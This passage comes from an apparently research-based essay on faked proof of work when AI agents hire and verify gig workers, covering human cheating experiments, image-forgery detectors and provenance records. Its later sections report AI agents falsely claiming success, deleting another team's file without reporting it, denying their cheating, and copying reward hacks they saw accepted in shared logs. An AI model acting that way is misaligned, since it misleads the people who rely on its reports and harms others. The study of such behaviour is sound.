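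The known cases are not a random sample of all fakes. Suppose workers send 1,000 fakes, of which 100 are crude and 900 careful, and the verifier catches half of the crude ones but only 2% of the careful ones. It will catch 50 crude fakes and 18 careful ones, so nearly three-quarters of the known cases will be crude, compared with a tenth of all fakes. Anyone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that most people who fake photographs do it crudely.

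If a better detector then caught 20% of the careful fakes, the number of detected cases would rise from 68 to 230 without anyone cheating more. A scandal can therefore be a sign that oversight is improving. News coverage distorts the record further, because a journalist is more likely to write about a synthetic photograph of a takeaway than about a worker who stood across the road from a locked shop. Rubric gaming hardly appears in the public record, perhaps because the evidence is genuine and there is no obvious crime to report.

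Known cases still show what is possible. One cloned app shows that a location stamp from a worker's phone can be false, even if that rarely happens. The cases also show who had a reason to cheat and which check exposed it. To estimate how often workers fake proof, someone has to examine ordinary records that nobody had complained about.

### Interviews that never took place

Survey researchers have come closer to doing this than most employers. Interviewers work alone in strangers' homes, and making up answers is much quicker than finding a family and asking them a hundred questions. Survey organisations therefore often revisit or telephone some of the households and look for odd patterns in the answers.

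Finn and Ranchhod (2017), in *Genuine Fakes*, examined faked interviews in South Africa's National Income Dynamics Study, which returns to the same people every few years. During the second round, the survey team discovered that some interviewers had made up interviews. Fieldwork was still going on, so the team sent other interviewers to those households. The researchers could then compare invented and real answers for the same households.

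The earlier round helped expose the fakes. An interviewer can guess a plausible income or height for an adult but is unlikely to guess the height a colleague measured two years before.

The known fakes were a small minority of the interviews, which is evidence that most interviewers did the work. The true number could be higher, since a careful or lucky interviewer could have faked interviews without being caught. The interviewers also worked for an organisation that checked on them, so people with less supervision might fake more.

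Finn and Ranchhod found that leaving the invented interviews in would have made little difference to averages and other simple results from a single round, but would have badly distorted estimates of how people's lives had changed between rounds. An interviewer who knows an area can invent a typical household, which won't shift an average by much. But the invented household has no connection with the real one visited two years earlier, so comparing the two produces changes that never happened.

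The same problem would affect the company that wants to know whether shops have changed. Suppose 95% of shops still keep their listed hours. A worker who never leaves home and reports that every shop is open as listed will be right 95% of the time. If the company checks answers by phoning the shops, it will expose only one fake in 20, far below the 56% needed to make honest work more profitable than faking in the shop example. The worker will also be wrong about the very shops the company was paying to find. To catch the other fakes, the company has to check whether the worker went to the shop, as well as whether the answer was right.

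## How workers behave when an AI judges them

Someone hired by an AI agent may know that a language model will read their report and release the money. To test whether this knowledge changes how people work, researchers in several experiments told some participants that an AI would judge them and others that a person would. Related experiments test whether people lie more readily to a machine than to a person.

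### Captions written for ChatGPT

For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Each wrote captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 pictures of daily life, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. They received $8, plus $1 for every caption that ranked in the top 30% for its picture. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that a graduate student would grade the captions, and told the rest that ChatGPT would. Everyone knew that the grades would depend on how interesting, effortful and accurate the captions were.

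Each caption competed only with others graded by the same judge. Participants who expected ChatGPT to grade generously had no reason to try less hard, because their rivals' grades would rise too. An earlier pilot used a pass mark, which is closer to a verification rubric, and gave similar results.

The researchers then had both ChatGPT and three graduate students grade all the captions, whichever judge the writer had expected.

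| | Expected a human judge | Expected ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.32 | 6.05 |
| Grade from the students, out of 9 | 4.97 | 5.07 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more in less time. Their captions were worse than others of the same length by 12.1% to 20.5% of a standard deviation, depending on who graded them and how. A drop of that size would move a median caption to between the 42nd and 45th percentile.

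Comparing captions of equal length may exaggerate the harm, because people who expected ChatGPT to judge them also wrote longer captions. A 250-character caption was about average for them but longer than average for people expecting a human, so the comparison sets typical captions from one group against unusually long ones from the other. Without the adjustment for length, the students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT. The evidence that a buyer would have been worse off with those captions is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they were longer.

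Participants may have written longer captions for the AI because they guessed wrong about what each judge wanted. An additional 100 characters raised the grades students gave by about one point and the grades ChatGPT gave by only half a point, so keeping captions short to please a human reader would have been a mistake.

AI judges still appeal to requesters because they are much cheaper than human ones. Grading every caption cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the three students, or about 52 cents per caption for each student. One student's check at that price is far too expensive for a caption worth a few cents, but it would add only about 2% to the cost of a $25 shop visit.

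### Why outside help did not explain the lower grades

Almog and colleagues treated pasting as a sign that someone had got help from another program, such as a chatbot. Pasting rose by 9.7 percentage points, or 93.3%, when ChatGPT was the judge. More pasting doesn't seem to explain the worse captions, because the students gave pasted captions higher grades, which should have raised the average. ChatGPT also preferred the captions written for a human, whether or not they contained pasted text.

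Pasting text explains why people who expected ChatGPT to judge their work finished faster. Captions without pasted text took nearly three times as long to write as captions with it, and the time difference between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for pasting.

The doubling of outside help is less certain than one might expect from 4,160 captions. Twenty-six people pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions and did roughly three-quarters of all the pasting. The gap between the groups is about 200 pasted captions, about as many as ten of these people produced, so it depends heavily on which group a few individuals happened to join.

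Getting help also wasn't against the rules in this experiment, and the researchers told participants afterwards that they had no objection to ChatGPT. Even so, only 13 of the 208 said they had used such a tool. When the researchers offered participants $1 for correctly predicting whether detection software would flag any of their captions, 29 predicted that it would.

### How many online workers use chatbots

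Many crowd workers used AI to do their tasks before AI judges became common. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro asked people on Prolific to summarise scientific abstracts, and trained a program to detect machine-written summaries. It estimated that about a third of the workers' summaries were machine-written. An earlier version of the paper (2023) dates the test to July 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

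In a follow-up with 720 workers, estimated chatbot use was 27.6% when the researchers did nothing to discourage it. It fell to 15.9% when they asked workers directly not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image, which made it harder to copy. Merely asking workers to use their own words had little effect. Of 31 workers whose submissions showed especially clear signs of chatbot use, only 11 admitted it.

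These figures are old, and the rate varies with the task. More recently, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reported that one laboratory found obviously machine-written answers in up to 45% of submissions. Some answers to questions about personal experience included a statement that the writer did not feel confusion as humans do. Careful users would have removed such phrases, so a count of obvious cases can miss many others.

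People can also hand over more kinds of tasks to AI than before. Economists often measure effort by paying people to do something tedious, assuming that a good result took work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight standard tasks of this kind to 23 language models. The models could do most of them accurately at negligible cost, and newer models did better.

Whether using a chatbot counts as faking depends on what the requester is paying for. A company that wants a good summary may be happy with a machine-written one. In Veselovsky and Horta Ribeiro's study, machine-written summaries kept more of the important keywords than human ones did (40.1% against 31.2%), though they were also more alike. But if a company pays 50 people to say how a drink tastes and they submit a chatbot's answers, those answers are fabricated, because they describe tastings that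 never happened.

### Volunteers who doubted the judge

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) studied people with a better reason to care about the work. In July and August 2025, they asked 2,280 Americans on Prolific to help with an unspecified good cause. The 1,491 who agreed then wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a food bank. The researchers randomly assigned them to expect a rating from either people or an AI, and to either earn money for a good rating or not. Those who could earn money for a good rating could get up to $1, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best.

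The researchers secretly timed the writing. They had also measured volunteers' commitment to the cause by asking how much priority the government should give to food shortages. Among the less committed half, volunteers who expected an AI judge wrote for 36 seconds less without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it, a reduction of 12% to 14%. The researchers detected no effect among the more committed half.

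When the judges were human, performance pay added about 42 seconds of writing across all the volunteers, so there was no sign here that it crowded out their motivation. The less committed volunteers still spent less time writing for an AI judge than for a human one offering the same bonus.

Message quality was only weakly related to writing time. A volunteer who spent an extra 162 seconds typically scored 0.08 standard deviations higher. Without performance pay, less committed volunteers still wrote worse messages for the AI, by 0.13 standard deviations according to human raters. Writing times may also have been shorter because more people had a chatbot draft the message, as the captioning results would suggest. In that case, writing time is a poor measure of effort.

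Abel and colleagues mainly attribute the effect on writing time to volunteers' doubts that the AI could recognise a good message, but those doubts explain only about a quarter of it. People who expected an AI judge rated the process as much less effective, and somewhat less fair and transparent. Accounting for their doubts about effectiveness reduced the effect from 41 seconds to 31. The more committed volunteers had similar doubts but kept writing. Doubt probably matters most to people who have little other reason to do the job well, as is true of many workers sent to photograph a stranger's shop.

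If so, what workers believe about a verifier can matter as much as how accurate it is. In the basic shop example, a verifier must catch 56% of fakes to deter a selfish worker. One that catches 60% should therefore be enough, but it won't deter a worker who believes it catches 40%. An employee might learn the true rate from colleagues who get caught, but someone who does a single job may never find out.

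It may be difficult to change people's belief that AI judges poorly. Abel and colleagues told one group of volunteers that the AI would judge messages by how sympathetic, moving and relatable they were. The volunteers believed this, but they still thought the AI judged poorly and didn't spend any longer writing. Frequent AI users had a better opinion of the AI judge, but they didn't work harder for it either.

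### Lower pay from an AI manager

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 382 players of the video game Minecraft to test whether people react badly when an AI judge underpays them. The players had three ten-minute rounds in which to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them and paid a bonus of 0, 20 or 50 cents. Some players had a human manager, and others had one of two AI systems.

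Human managers paid an average of 29 cents a round, while an AI that followed rules written by people paid 18 cents, about 40% less. The AI's workers still reported no less motivation and found their treatment just as fair. Workers who got a lower rating from a human manager than they thought they deserved felt much more unfairly treated. They minded less when the low rating came from this AI, perhaps because a low rating from a program does not feel like an insult.

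This tolerance seems to have a limit. The second AI, trained on people's assessments of recorded games, paid only 11 cents, and motivation and perceived fairness fell. Because the systems differed in both how they judged and how much they paid, we can't tell which difference caused the drop.

The result suggests that marketplace workers may react more calmly when an AI verifier wrongly rejects their work than when a person does. Requesters who rely on complaints to discover false rejections could then receive too few to notice the problem. But the players had no proof to fake and their sessions lasted only about 40 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether underpaid workers would eventually quit or cheat.

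### Reporting coin tosses to a person or a machine

In *Honesty in the Digital Age*, Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche (2018) measured lying rather than lower effort or outside help. In 2013 and 2014 they asked 468 students in Zurich to toss a coin ten times at home and report the results. Each toss reported as successful paid 2 Swiss francs, about $2. Nobody else could see the coin, and the researchers promised not to ask questions.

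Some students reported to a person over an internet call without video. Others filled in a web form. If a group reports a share *p* of its tosses as successful, and nobody lies to their own disadvantage, the share of unsuccessful tosses they falsely reported as successful is

cheating rate = 2p − 1.

Honest reports would average about 50%, which corresponds to a cheating rate of zero. The cheating rate was 7.6% among students who spoke to a person and 23.4%, about three times as high, among those who used the form.

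Results from two further groups suggest that the presence of a person mattered more than whether students spoke or typed. Students who typed their results to a person in a chat window cheated at a rate of 11.8%, which was not clearly different from the rate on a call. Those who spoke to an automated line that played recordings of the experimenters' voices cheated at 20.2%, close to the rate among those using the form.

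Students also told bolder lies to machines. By chance, eight or more successes out of ten should happen about 5.5% of the time, but students reported such results to a person 8.4% of the time and to a machine 20.9% of the time. They reported moderately lucky results about equally often to both. This fits the finding by Abeler and colleagues that people want to look honest as well as be honest, since a program is unlikely to think badly of them.

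In a second experiment, new students tossed coins under identical conditions and then chose how to report another round. For each additional success they had claimed in the first round, they were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the web form over a call. Some students who claimed many successes had just been lucky, so the preference among cheats is probably stronger. If the same happens on marketplaces, jobs that an AI visibly runs will attract more people willing to fake proof of their work.

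None of these machines was an AI in the current sense. A web form can't ask a follow-up question or point out that nine heads in ten coin flips is unusual. A newer experiment, *Would I lie to you?* (Biener and Waeber, 2024), used a chatbot and also found that people were more honest with a human, according to a summary in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025).

### When the machine can catch a lie

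The Zurich students could lie safely, but a worker who fakes a photograph might be caught, so Protte and Mir Djawadi added checks and penalties. In December 2023, 170 students in Germany each drew a numbered card and privately reported its number, from 1 to 6. One winner per session could receive €15 times the number reported. Unknown to the students, nearly every card was a 2, so the researchers could tell who had exaggerated.

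Higher reports were more likely to trigger a check, and bigger exaggerations were more likely to bring a penalty. Someone who drew a 2 and claimed a 6 had a 60% chance of being checked and, if checked, a two-thirds chance of being penalized. That meant a 60% chance of keeping €90 and a 40% chance of dropping to €15, for an average of €60, compared with €30 for an honest report.

Some students expected a person to carry out this procedure, and others expected a computer algorithm. The researchers explained the rules to some students and hid them from others, but the actual odds were always the same.

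| Checker | Rules | Honest | Exaggerated, but not fully | Claimed a 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Explained | 52.1% | 35.4% | 12.5% |
| Algorithm | Explained | 51.2% | 39.0% | 9.7% |
| Person | Hidden | 60.5% | 18.6% | 20.9% |
| Algorithm | Hidden | 42.1% | 10.5% | 47.4% |

When students didn't know the rules, 47.4% of those checked by an algorithm told the biggest possible lie, compared with 20.9% of those checked by a person. There was almost no difference when students knew the rules. Protte and Mir Djawadi suggest that people see lying to an opaque machine as gambling rather than deceiving someone.

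Each group had only 38 to 48 students, so the difference between a person and an algorithm under hidden rules could shrink in a larger study. The evidence that hiding an algorithm's rules led to bigger lies is stronger, because that difference was very large. The share of students who lied at all did not differ reliably between the groups. A person looked at the card even in the algorithm groups, so a fully automatic check might produce a different result.

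This is a reason for an agent's verifier to tell workers how likely a check is and what happens if they fail it. It can do so without revealing everything it looks for. Workers who know that a photo only has to show a legible shop sign can take it from across the road. Knowing that the company revisits one shop in five doesn't help them fake proof.

Workers may also use AI assistants themselves. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. More than 80% cheated when they only had to give the machine a goal, and fewer did when they had to specify its rules. A worker who tells an assistant to "get this job approved" can let it decide whether to invent a report, and may feel less responsible for the lie if it does.

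### From captions to shop visits

The written tasks are closer to agent-run markets than they first seem, because plain text was the most common kind of evidence in YeckehZaare's audit of listings. A chatbot can describe a shop visit as easily as it can describe a picture, so a longer and more polished report is weak evidence that anyone visited the shop. The captioning results suggest that workers may produce such reports more often when they expect a model to read them.

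None of these experiments involved a journey or a photograph, so they can't show how much fabrication an AI verifier would cause. To illustrate the possible effect in theory, suppose a worker would give up $8 to avoid lying to a person but only $5 to avoid lying to a program. In the basic shop example, a human verifier would need to catch 24% of fakes to keep this worker honest, and an AI verifier would need to catch 36%. The AI could still deter more faking than the person if it were sufficiently better at detecting fakes.

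The captioning experiment used GPT-4o in November 2024, and the fundraising experiment used GPT-4. Nobody appears to have published a replication with a 2026 model. Workers might trust better models more as judges, but better models also make it easier for workers to generate the work instead of doing it themselves, so it is hard to guess whether the effects have grown or shrunk.

Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered a trial, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, to run until the end of December. It will test how pay and bonuses affect the use of language models in online surveys, and whether technical barriers, moral appeals and penalties reduce it. To learn about physical tasks, researchers would need to send workers to real shops, assign them a human or an AI verifier at random, and check independently who went.

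## How well AI verifiers catch faked evidence

The experiments with captions and coin tosses tested how people behave when they expect a machine to judge them. Whether faking pays also depends on how often the machine is right. Researchers tested this repeatedly in 2026, but mostly on images that weren't submitted as proof of paid work.

### What an automated check involves

A thorough verifier compares the worker's photograph of the shop with the rubric, for instance by looking for a legible name. It searches earlier submissions for a copy of the picture, then compares the time and location stored in the file with those of the task. It also looks for signs that software generated or altered the image.

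| Kind of faking | Checks it can pass | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| An old photograph of the shop | Rubric, genuineness | Novelty, if the verifier has a copy, or time and place |
| An AI-generated picture | Rubric, novelty | Genuineness |
| A real photograph with a small edit | Rubric, novelty, time and place | Genuineness |
| A real photograph of the locked shop from across the road | All four | None |

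A false excuse avoids every check, because there is no picture to examine.

Searching for copies of a photo works only if the verifier has seen it before. A merchant interviewed for *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (2026) described a customer who used one manipulated photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. The photo was new to each shop, so only a shared record would have exposed it. A photo's time and location are also weak evidence, because phones usually store them as ordinary metadata. Young, Vaughan and colleagues warn in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that such metadata is easy to edit.

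Every added check can also reject honest work. If four checks each wrongly reject 5% of honest submissions, and their errors are independent, an honest submission will fail at least one check about 19% of the time.

### Does the photograph meet the rubric?

*RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, October 2026) is the closest test of this step. It tested how well 26 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could judge photographs as proof of physical work. The researchers used computer-generated scenes of solar panel installation and vehicle repair, so they knew exactly what each picture showed. A typical requirement was a tape measure standing upright against a solar panel, with the number legible.

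| Model, October 2026 | Inadequate photographs accepted | Adequate photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 23% | 22% |

A false rejection rate of 32% would be a serious problem. It is about twice the rate of the Udaipur photo rule, which rejected about 16% of the days when schools were open. In the shop example, it would raise the share of fakes the verifier must catch from 56% to 88%.

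The models may be somewhat better than the table suggests, because people disagree about what counts as adequate. The program that supplied the correct answers agreed with the majority of human raters on 82% of a sample of 95 pictures. The raters would have accepted 18% of the pictures it rejected, so some of the models' false acceptances may have been reasonable. The best models did about as well as a single human rater, and Opus 5.5 and Astra cost one or two cents a picture.

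In the scenes where the researchers could trace the mistakes, most wrong rejections happened because the models misread the picture. On average, the models misclassified upright tape measures as tilted 75% of the time. They were much better at reading text, so they could probably confirm a shop's name more reliably than whether its door was slightly open.

Models can also overlook something missing. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models on photographs from which an editor had removed an essential part. The models often reported the part as clearly or partly visible. This would matter to a requester paying someone to install such a part.

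None of these pictures came from someone trying to deceive the verifier, and neither did those in *RUIBench* (2026), a November test in which AI agents operated robots. Claude Code claimed success in 82% of its failed attempts, and Codex in 71%. A separate model that saw only the final images, which the agents had also received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. A second opinion evidently helps, but this one would still have accepted about a fifth to a third of the false claims.

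AI judges can also be inconsistent. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three identical copies of a piece of office work to the data company Scale AI's own judge, which scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175. Another judge gave a financial memo credit for charts that the judge could not see.

Conventional programs gave identical copies identical scores, but they failed none of the 38 documents in which the researchers had corrupted the most important number. In 25 cases the program missed the error. In the other 13 it detected the error, but the total score barely fell because so many other items were correct. A photo rubric that averages its conditions could likewise give a passing score to a sharp, well-lit picture of the wrong shop.

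### Is it a photograph at all?

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people correctly identified 76% of AI-generated images and 74% of real photographs. Later that year, Pavão found in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* that 165 people averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Pavão deliberately chose difficult images, so comparing the two results doesn't show how quickly generators improved.

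*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) used pictures more like proof of completion, including receipts, deliveries and damaged goods. The study included 200 real photographs and 1,200 imitations made by six generators. The 136 participants caught 65% of the fakes they gave a verdict on and wrongly rejected 36% of the real photographs. They rejected 51% of the real receipts, often because of creases and warping that are normal on thermal paper.

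Four general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, made the opposite mistake. They rejected none of the real photographs but caught only 44% of the fakes on average, and just 5.9% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, whose fakes were the hardest to catch. Using all four together would not have helped much, because they tended to miss the same images. The same 39% of the fakes got past every model, compared with an expected 10% if their mistakes were unrelated.

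Those results date from June 2026. In October, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 638 real photographs and 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as evidence for false claims. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall accuracy, catching 60% of the fakes and wrongly rejecting 1.6% of the real photographs. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 41% and wrongly rejected 1.7%.

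Even 60% may be too high an estimate for photographs of ordinary jobs. The general-purpose models sometimes relied on a watermark, a caption or knowledge of a news event, and a picture of a shop usually has no caption and shows nothing that was in the news. For 12 posts, cropping the image removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, and the models' average catch rate fell by 45 percentage points.

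One of the images had been used to fake proof of completed work. According to the Chinese newspaper Dazhong News, someone submitted a photograph with two parked vehicles edited out as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems Yu and colleagues tested both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. For 17 of the 20 edited images with known originals, most systems accepted both versions.

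### Images from unfamiliar generators

Specialist detectors look for statistical traces in an image, such as unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels. Different generators leave different traces, so a detector that learns to recognise one generator's images may not recognise another's. In *SciFigDetect* (April 2026), a test on scientific figures, a detector scored 97.6% on images from the generator it had trained on and 28.4% on images from another.

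A detector's high score on one collection of images can be misleading, because it may do badly on another. *Scaling Up AI-Generated Image Detection with Generator-Aware Prototypes* (2025) reported that a detector called SAFE scored over 95% on three collections and about 50% on three others. In *AIGI-26* (November 2026), Ding, Wang and colleagues tested SAFE on 253,200 images, half of them from 26 recent generators. It caught 0.2% of the generated ones. Most of the other 14 ready-made detectors also scored close to 50%.

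Training on newer images helped a lot. The best detector, which Ding and colleagues designed, reached 88.5% accuracy after training on part of the collection. But its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two collections it had not trained on. On the first, it missed 35% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 26% of the real photographs.

*Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026), also from November, describes a detector trained on images from a single generator. It scored 96% and 99.7% on two collections from generators it had never seen, and at least 95% on images gathered online. This could be an advance, but similar scores have failed to carry over before. Yu and colleagues built a detector that averaged 95% across eight earlier tests but caught only 23% of their circulating fakes.

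An average score across image generators also overstates how well a verifier catches cheating, because a worker who wants to cheat can choose the generator. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (November 2026), one detector scored 99.8% on images from an early version of Stable Diffusion and 76.3% on images from GPT-Image-2. The lower score better indicates how the detector would perform against current fakes.

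### Signed capture records

Instead of looking for signs of forgery, a requester can ask for a file that carries a signed record of where it came from. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Microsoft helped to found, publishes a standard for these records. C2PA (2025) explains how they work:

1. The camera or app records how it created the file.
2. It calculates a code from the file's contents and puts the code in the record. Any later change to the file would produce a different code.
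3. It adds a digital signature, with a certificate that identifies the signer.
4. If it is online, it can obtain a time-stamp from an independent service.
5. The verifier recalculates the code, checks the signature and confirms that the certificate traces back to a trusted issuer.

A valid C2PA record shows that the file came from a particular signer and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA states that the check does not establish whether the recorded information is "true". A signing camera would produce a valid record for the locked shop, and also for a printed photograph placed in front of it. Some Indian officials submitted photographs of photographs as attendance records.

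The time-stamp shows only that the file existed by a certain moment. The requester still has to trust the clock in the camera or app to know that the worker took the picture on Tuesday and not the month before.

The record is also only as secure as the device that signs it, and on a marketplace the worker usually owns the device. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional camera working offline cannot provide high confidence. They recommend building secure enclaves (protected areas of hardware) into cameras and phones. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can show how secure the signing device or software is, so a verifier could give less weight to evidence from a weakly protected phone.

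A photograph without a C2PA record may still be genuine. According to C2PA's security notes, the standard does not prevent someone from removing the record completely, and many cameras never create one. A requester who insists on a record would reject honest workers whose phones can't produce one.

### Why most refused workers may be honest

Suppose workers send 1,000 submissions, of which 50 are fake, and the verifier catches 80% of the fakes but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest work. It rejects 40 fakes and pays for the other 10. It also rejects about 48 of the 950 honest submissions. Of the roughly 88 submissions it rejects, 54% are honest.

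This happens because honest submissions are so much more common that a small error rate affects many of them. If *b* is the share of submissions that are fake, *p* the share of fakes the verifier catches and *r* the share of honest work it rejects, then

honest share of refusals = r(1 − b) / [r(1 − b) + pb].

With the same verifier, 86% of refused submissions would be honest if only 1% of all submissions were fake, and 20% would be honest if a fifth were fake. In the example with 50 fakes, a platform that banned everyone whose work it refused would ban more honest workers than dishonest ones.

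The next table applies error rates from the tests above to the same 1,000 submissions. The last column subtracts the false rejection rate from the catch rate. In the shop example with no further penalty, honest work pays at least as well as faking only if this difference is 56 percentage points or more.

| Verifier and test | Fakes paid, out of 50 | Honest workers refused, out of 950 | Honest share of refusals | Catch rate minus false rejections |
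|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 10 | 48 | 54% | 75 points |
| Untrained people, June 2026 (Tan and colleagues) | 17 | 340 | 91% | 30 points |
| Average of four models on the hardest generator, June 2026 (Tan and colleagues) | 47 | 0 | 0% | 6 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash on circulating fakes, October 2026 (Yu and colleagues) | 20 | 15 | 33% | 58 points |
| Best retrained detector on an unfamiliar collection, November 2026 (Ding and colleagues) | 17 | 244 | 88% | 40 points |

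Of the tested verifiers, only Gemini 3.8 Flash would deter a purely selfish worker, by a narrow margin. These figures are for a single check on images of other subjects, so error rates would differ in a real system that also compared locations or searched for copies.

### Will better models solve the problem?

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that they might. In June 2026, the best of 14 models averaged 87% accuracy across real and generated portraits, about the same as the 88.5% average for adults in their twenties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 caught all 132 fakes but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. In the example of 1,000 submissions, those rates would mean paying for no fakes but refusing to pay 216 honest workers.

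Software may also keep detecting fakes after people no longer can. In *DF26* (2026), a September test on video, people labelled clips from the hardest generator as fake 25% of the time and real clips as fake 24% of the time, so they could hardly tell the difference. Detectors could still find traces that people couldn't see. Requesters who ask for video may therefore be better off checking it with software than with a human reviewer.

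However, the generators in the portrait study dated from July 2025, so the fakes were about a year older than the models judging them. GPT-5.6 Sol's comparable score on the circulating fakes in October was 69.4%. The subjects and instructions also differed, so the age of the generators can't explain the whole drop. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), another October study, six models caught an average of only 50.4% of faces generated by Gemini 3, the lowest rate for any generator in the study.

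AI verifiers seem more certain to improve at checking evidence against the rubric than at detecting fakes. Improvements in reading a tape measure, for example, should last because nobody is trying to make tape measures harder to read. But companies that make image generators want their output to look like photographs, so each new release may make detectors less accurate. A verifier could regain its accuracy through retraining, but it would probably pay for some fakes first.

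Even perfect detection of synthetic images would not flag the genuine photograph taken from across the road. A better model might detect that the picture doesn't show whether the shop is open and withhold payment. But the worker would have met every condition in the rubric, and the map company still wouldn't know whether the shop was open.

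## Designing oversight that depends on reported proof

Even with a good verifier, the map company has to decide how far to trust the photographs it accepts. Suppose the verifier catches 60% of fakes and wrongly rejects 1.6% of honest work, as Gemini 3.8 Flash did with images that had circulated online. If 5% of submissions are fake, about 2% of the accepted ones will be fake. If 30% of submissions are fake, that share rises to about 15%, though the accepted photographs could look equally convincing in both cases.

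With *b* again standing for the share of submissions that are fake, *p* for the catch rate and *r* for the false rejection rate,

fake share of accepted work = b(1 − p) / [b(1 − p) + (1 − b)(1 − r)].

The company can't estimate *b* from the photographs. It also can't safely use a value of *p* from a test on other images, because its own workers may fake differently. To estimate *b* and *p*, it needs information that the workers did not supply.

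### The agent can misreport too

When an editor at the map company asks an agent whether a shop is open, the editor relies on two reports, one from the worker to the agent and one from the agent to the editor. The agent might tell the editor that the shop is open when the worker sent only a blurred photograph or an excuse for not visiting, or when the agent hired nobody but claimed that it had.

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tested 20 models in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, and measured how often each one cheated. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage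 deleted a file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was also the most accurate model in Yu and colleagues' test of circulating fakes. A company that chose an agent for its skill at spotting fake photographs could therefore get one that is unusually prone to cheating. The cheating rates come from computer tasks, so they don't show how often an agent would mislead its user about a shop.

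Asking the agent whether it followed the rules may not help much. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all of them cheated. When the testers asked afterwards, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI used another model to look for cheating in each agent's reasoning and actions. That model can miss cases, so AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds.

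### How one accepted cheat spreads

Agents can also become more likely to cheat when they see that another agent's cheating was accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules forbade working around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

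Correcting the record afterwards only partly solved the problem. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Agents may have learned how to cheat from the record, as well as taking it as permission.

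The map company could face a similar problem if its agents share a log of past jobs. Once one agent has approved a photograph taken from across the road, others may treat such photographs as good enough. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. The company could pay the worker promptly but keep the job out of the shared log until the period for auditing it has ended.

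The faulty test also resembles a rubric that rejects honest work. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did when the record was empty. All of this evidence comes from programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so it is unclear how often a chain of cheating would start by itself.

### Why the agent shouldn't decide when to check

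An agent may also skip checks because they cost more than they gain. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, modelled employees who hand work to an AI and choose how carefully to check it. The same reasoning applies when an agent hands work to a person. Put simply, checking benefits the go-between only if

chance of an error × chance of finding it × gain from correcting it > cost of checking.

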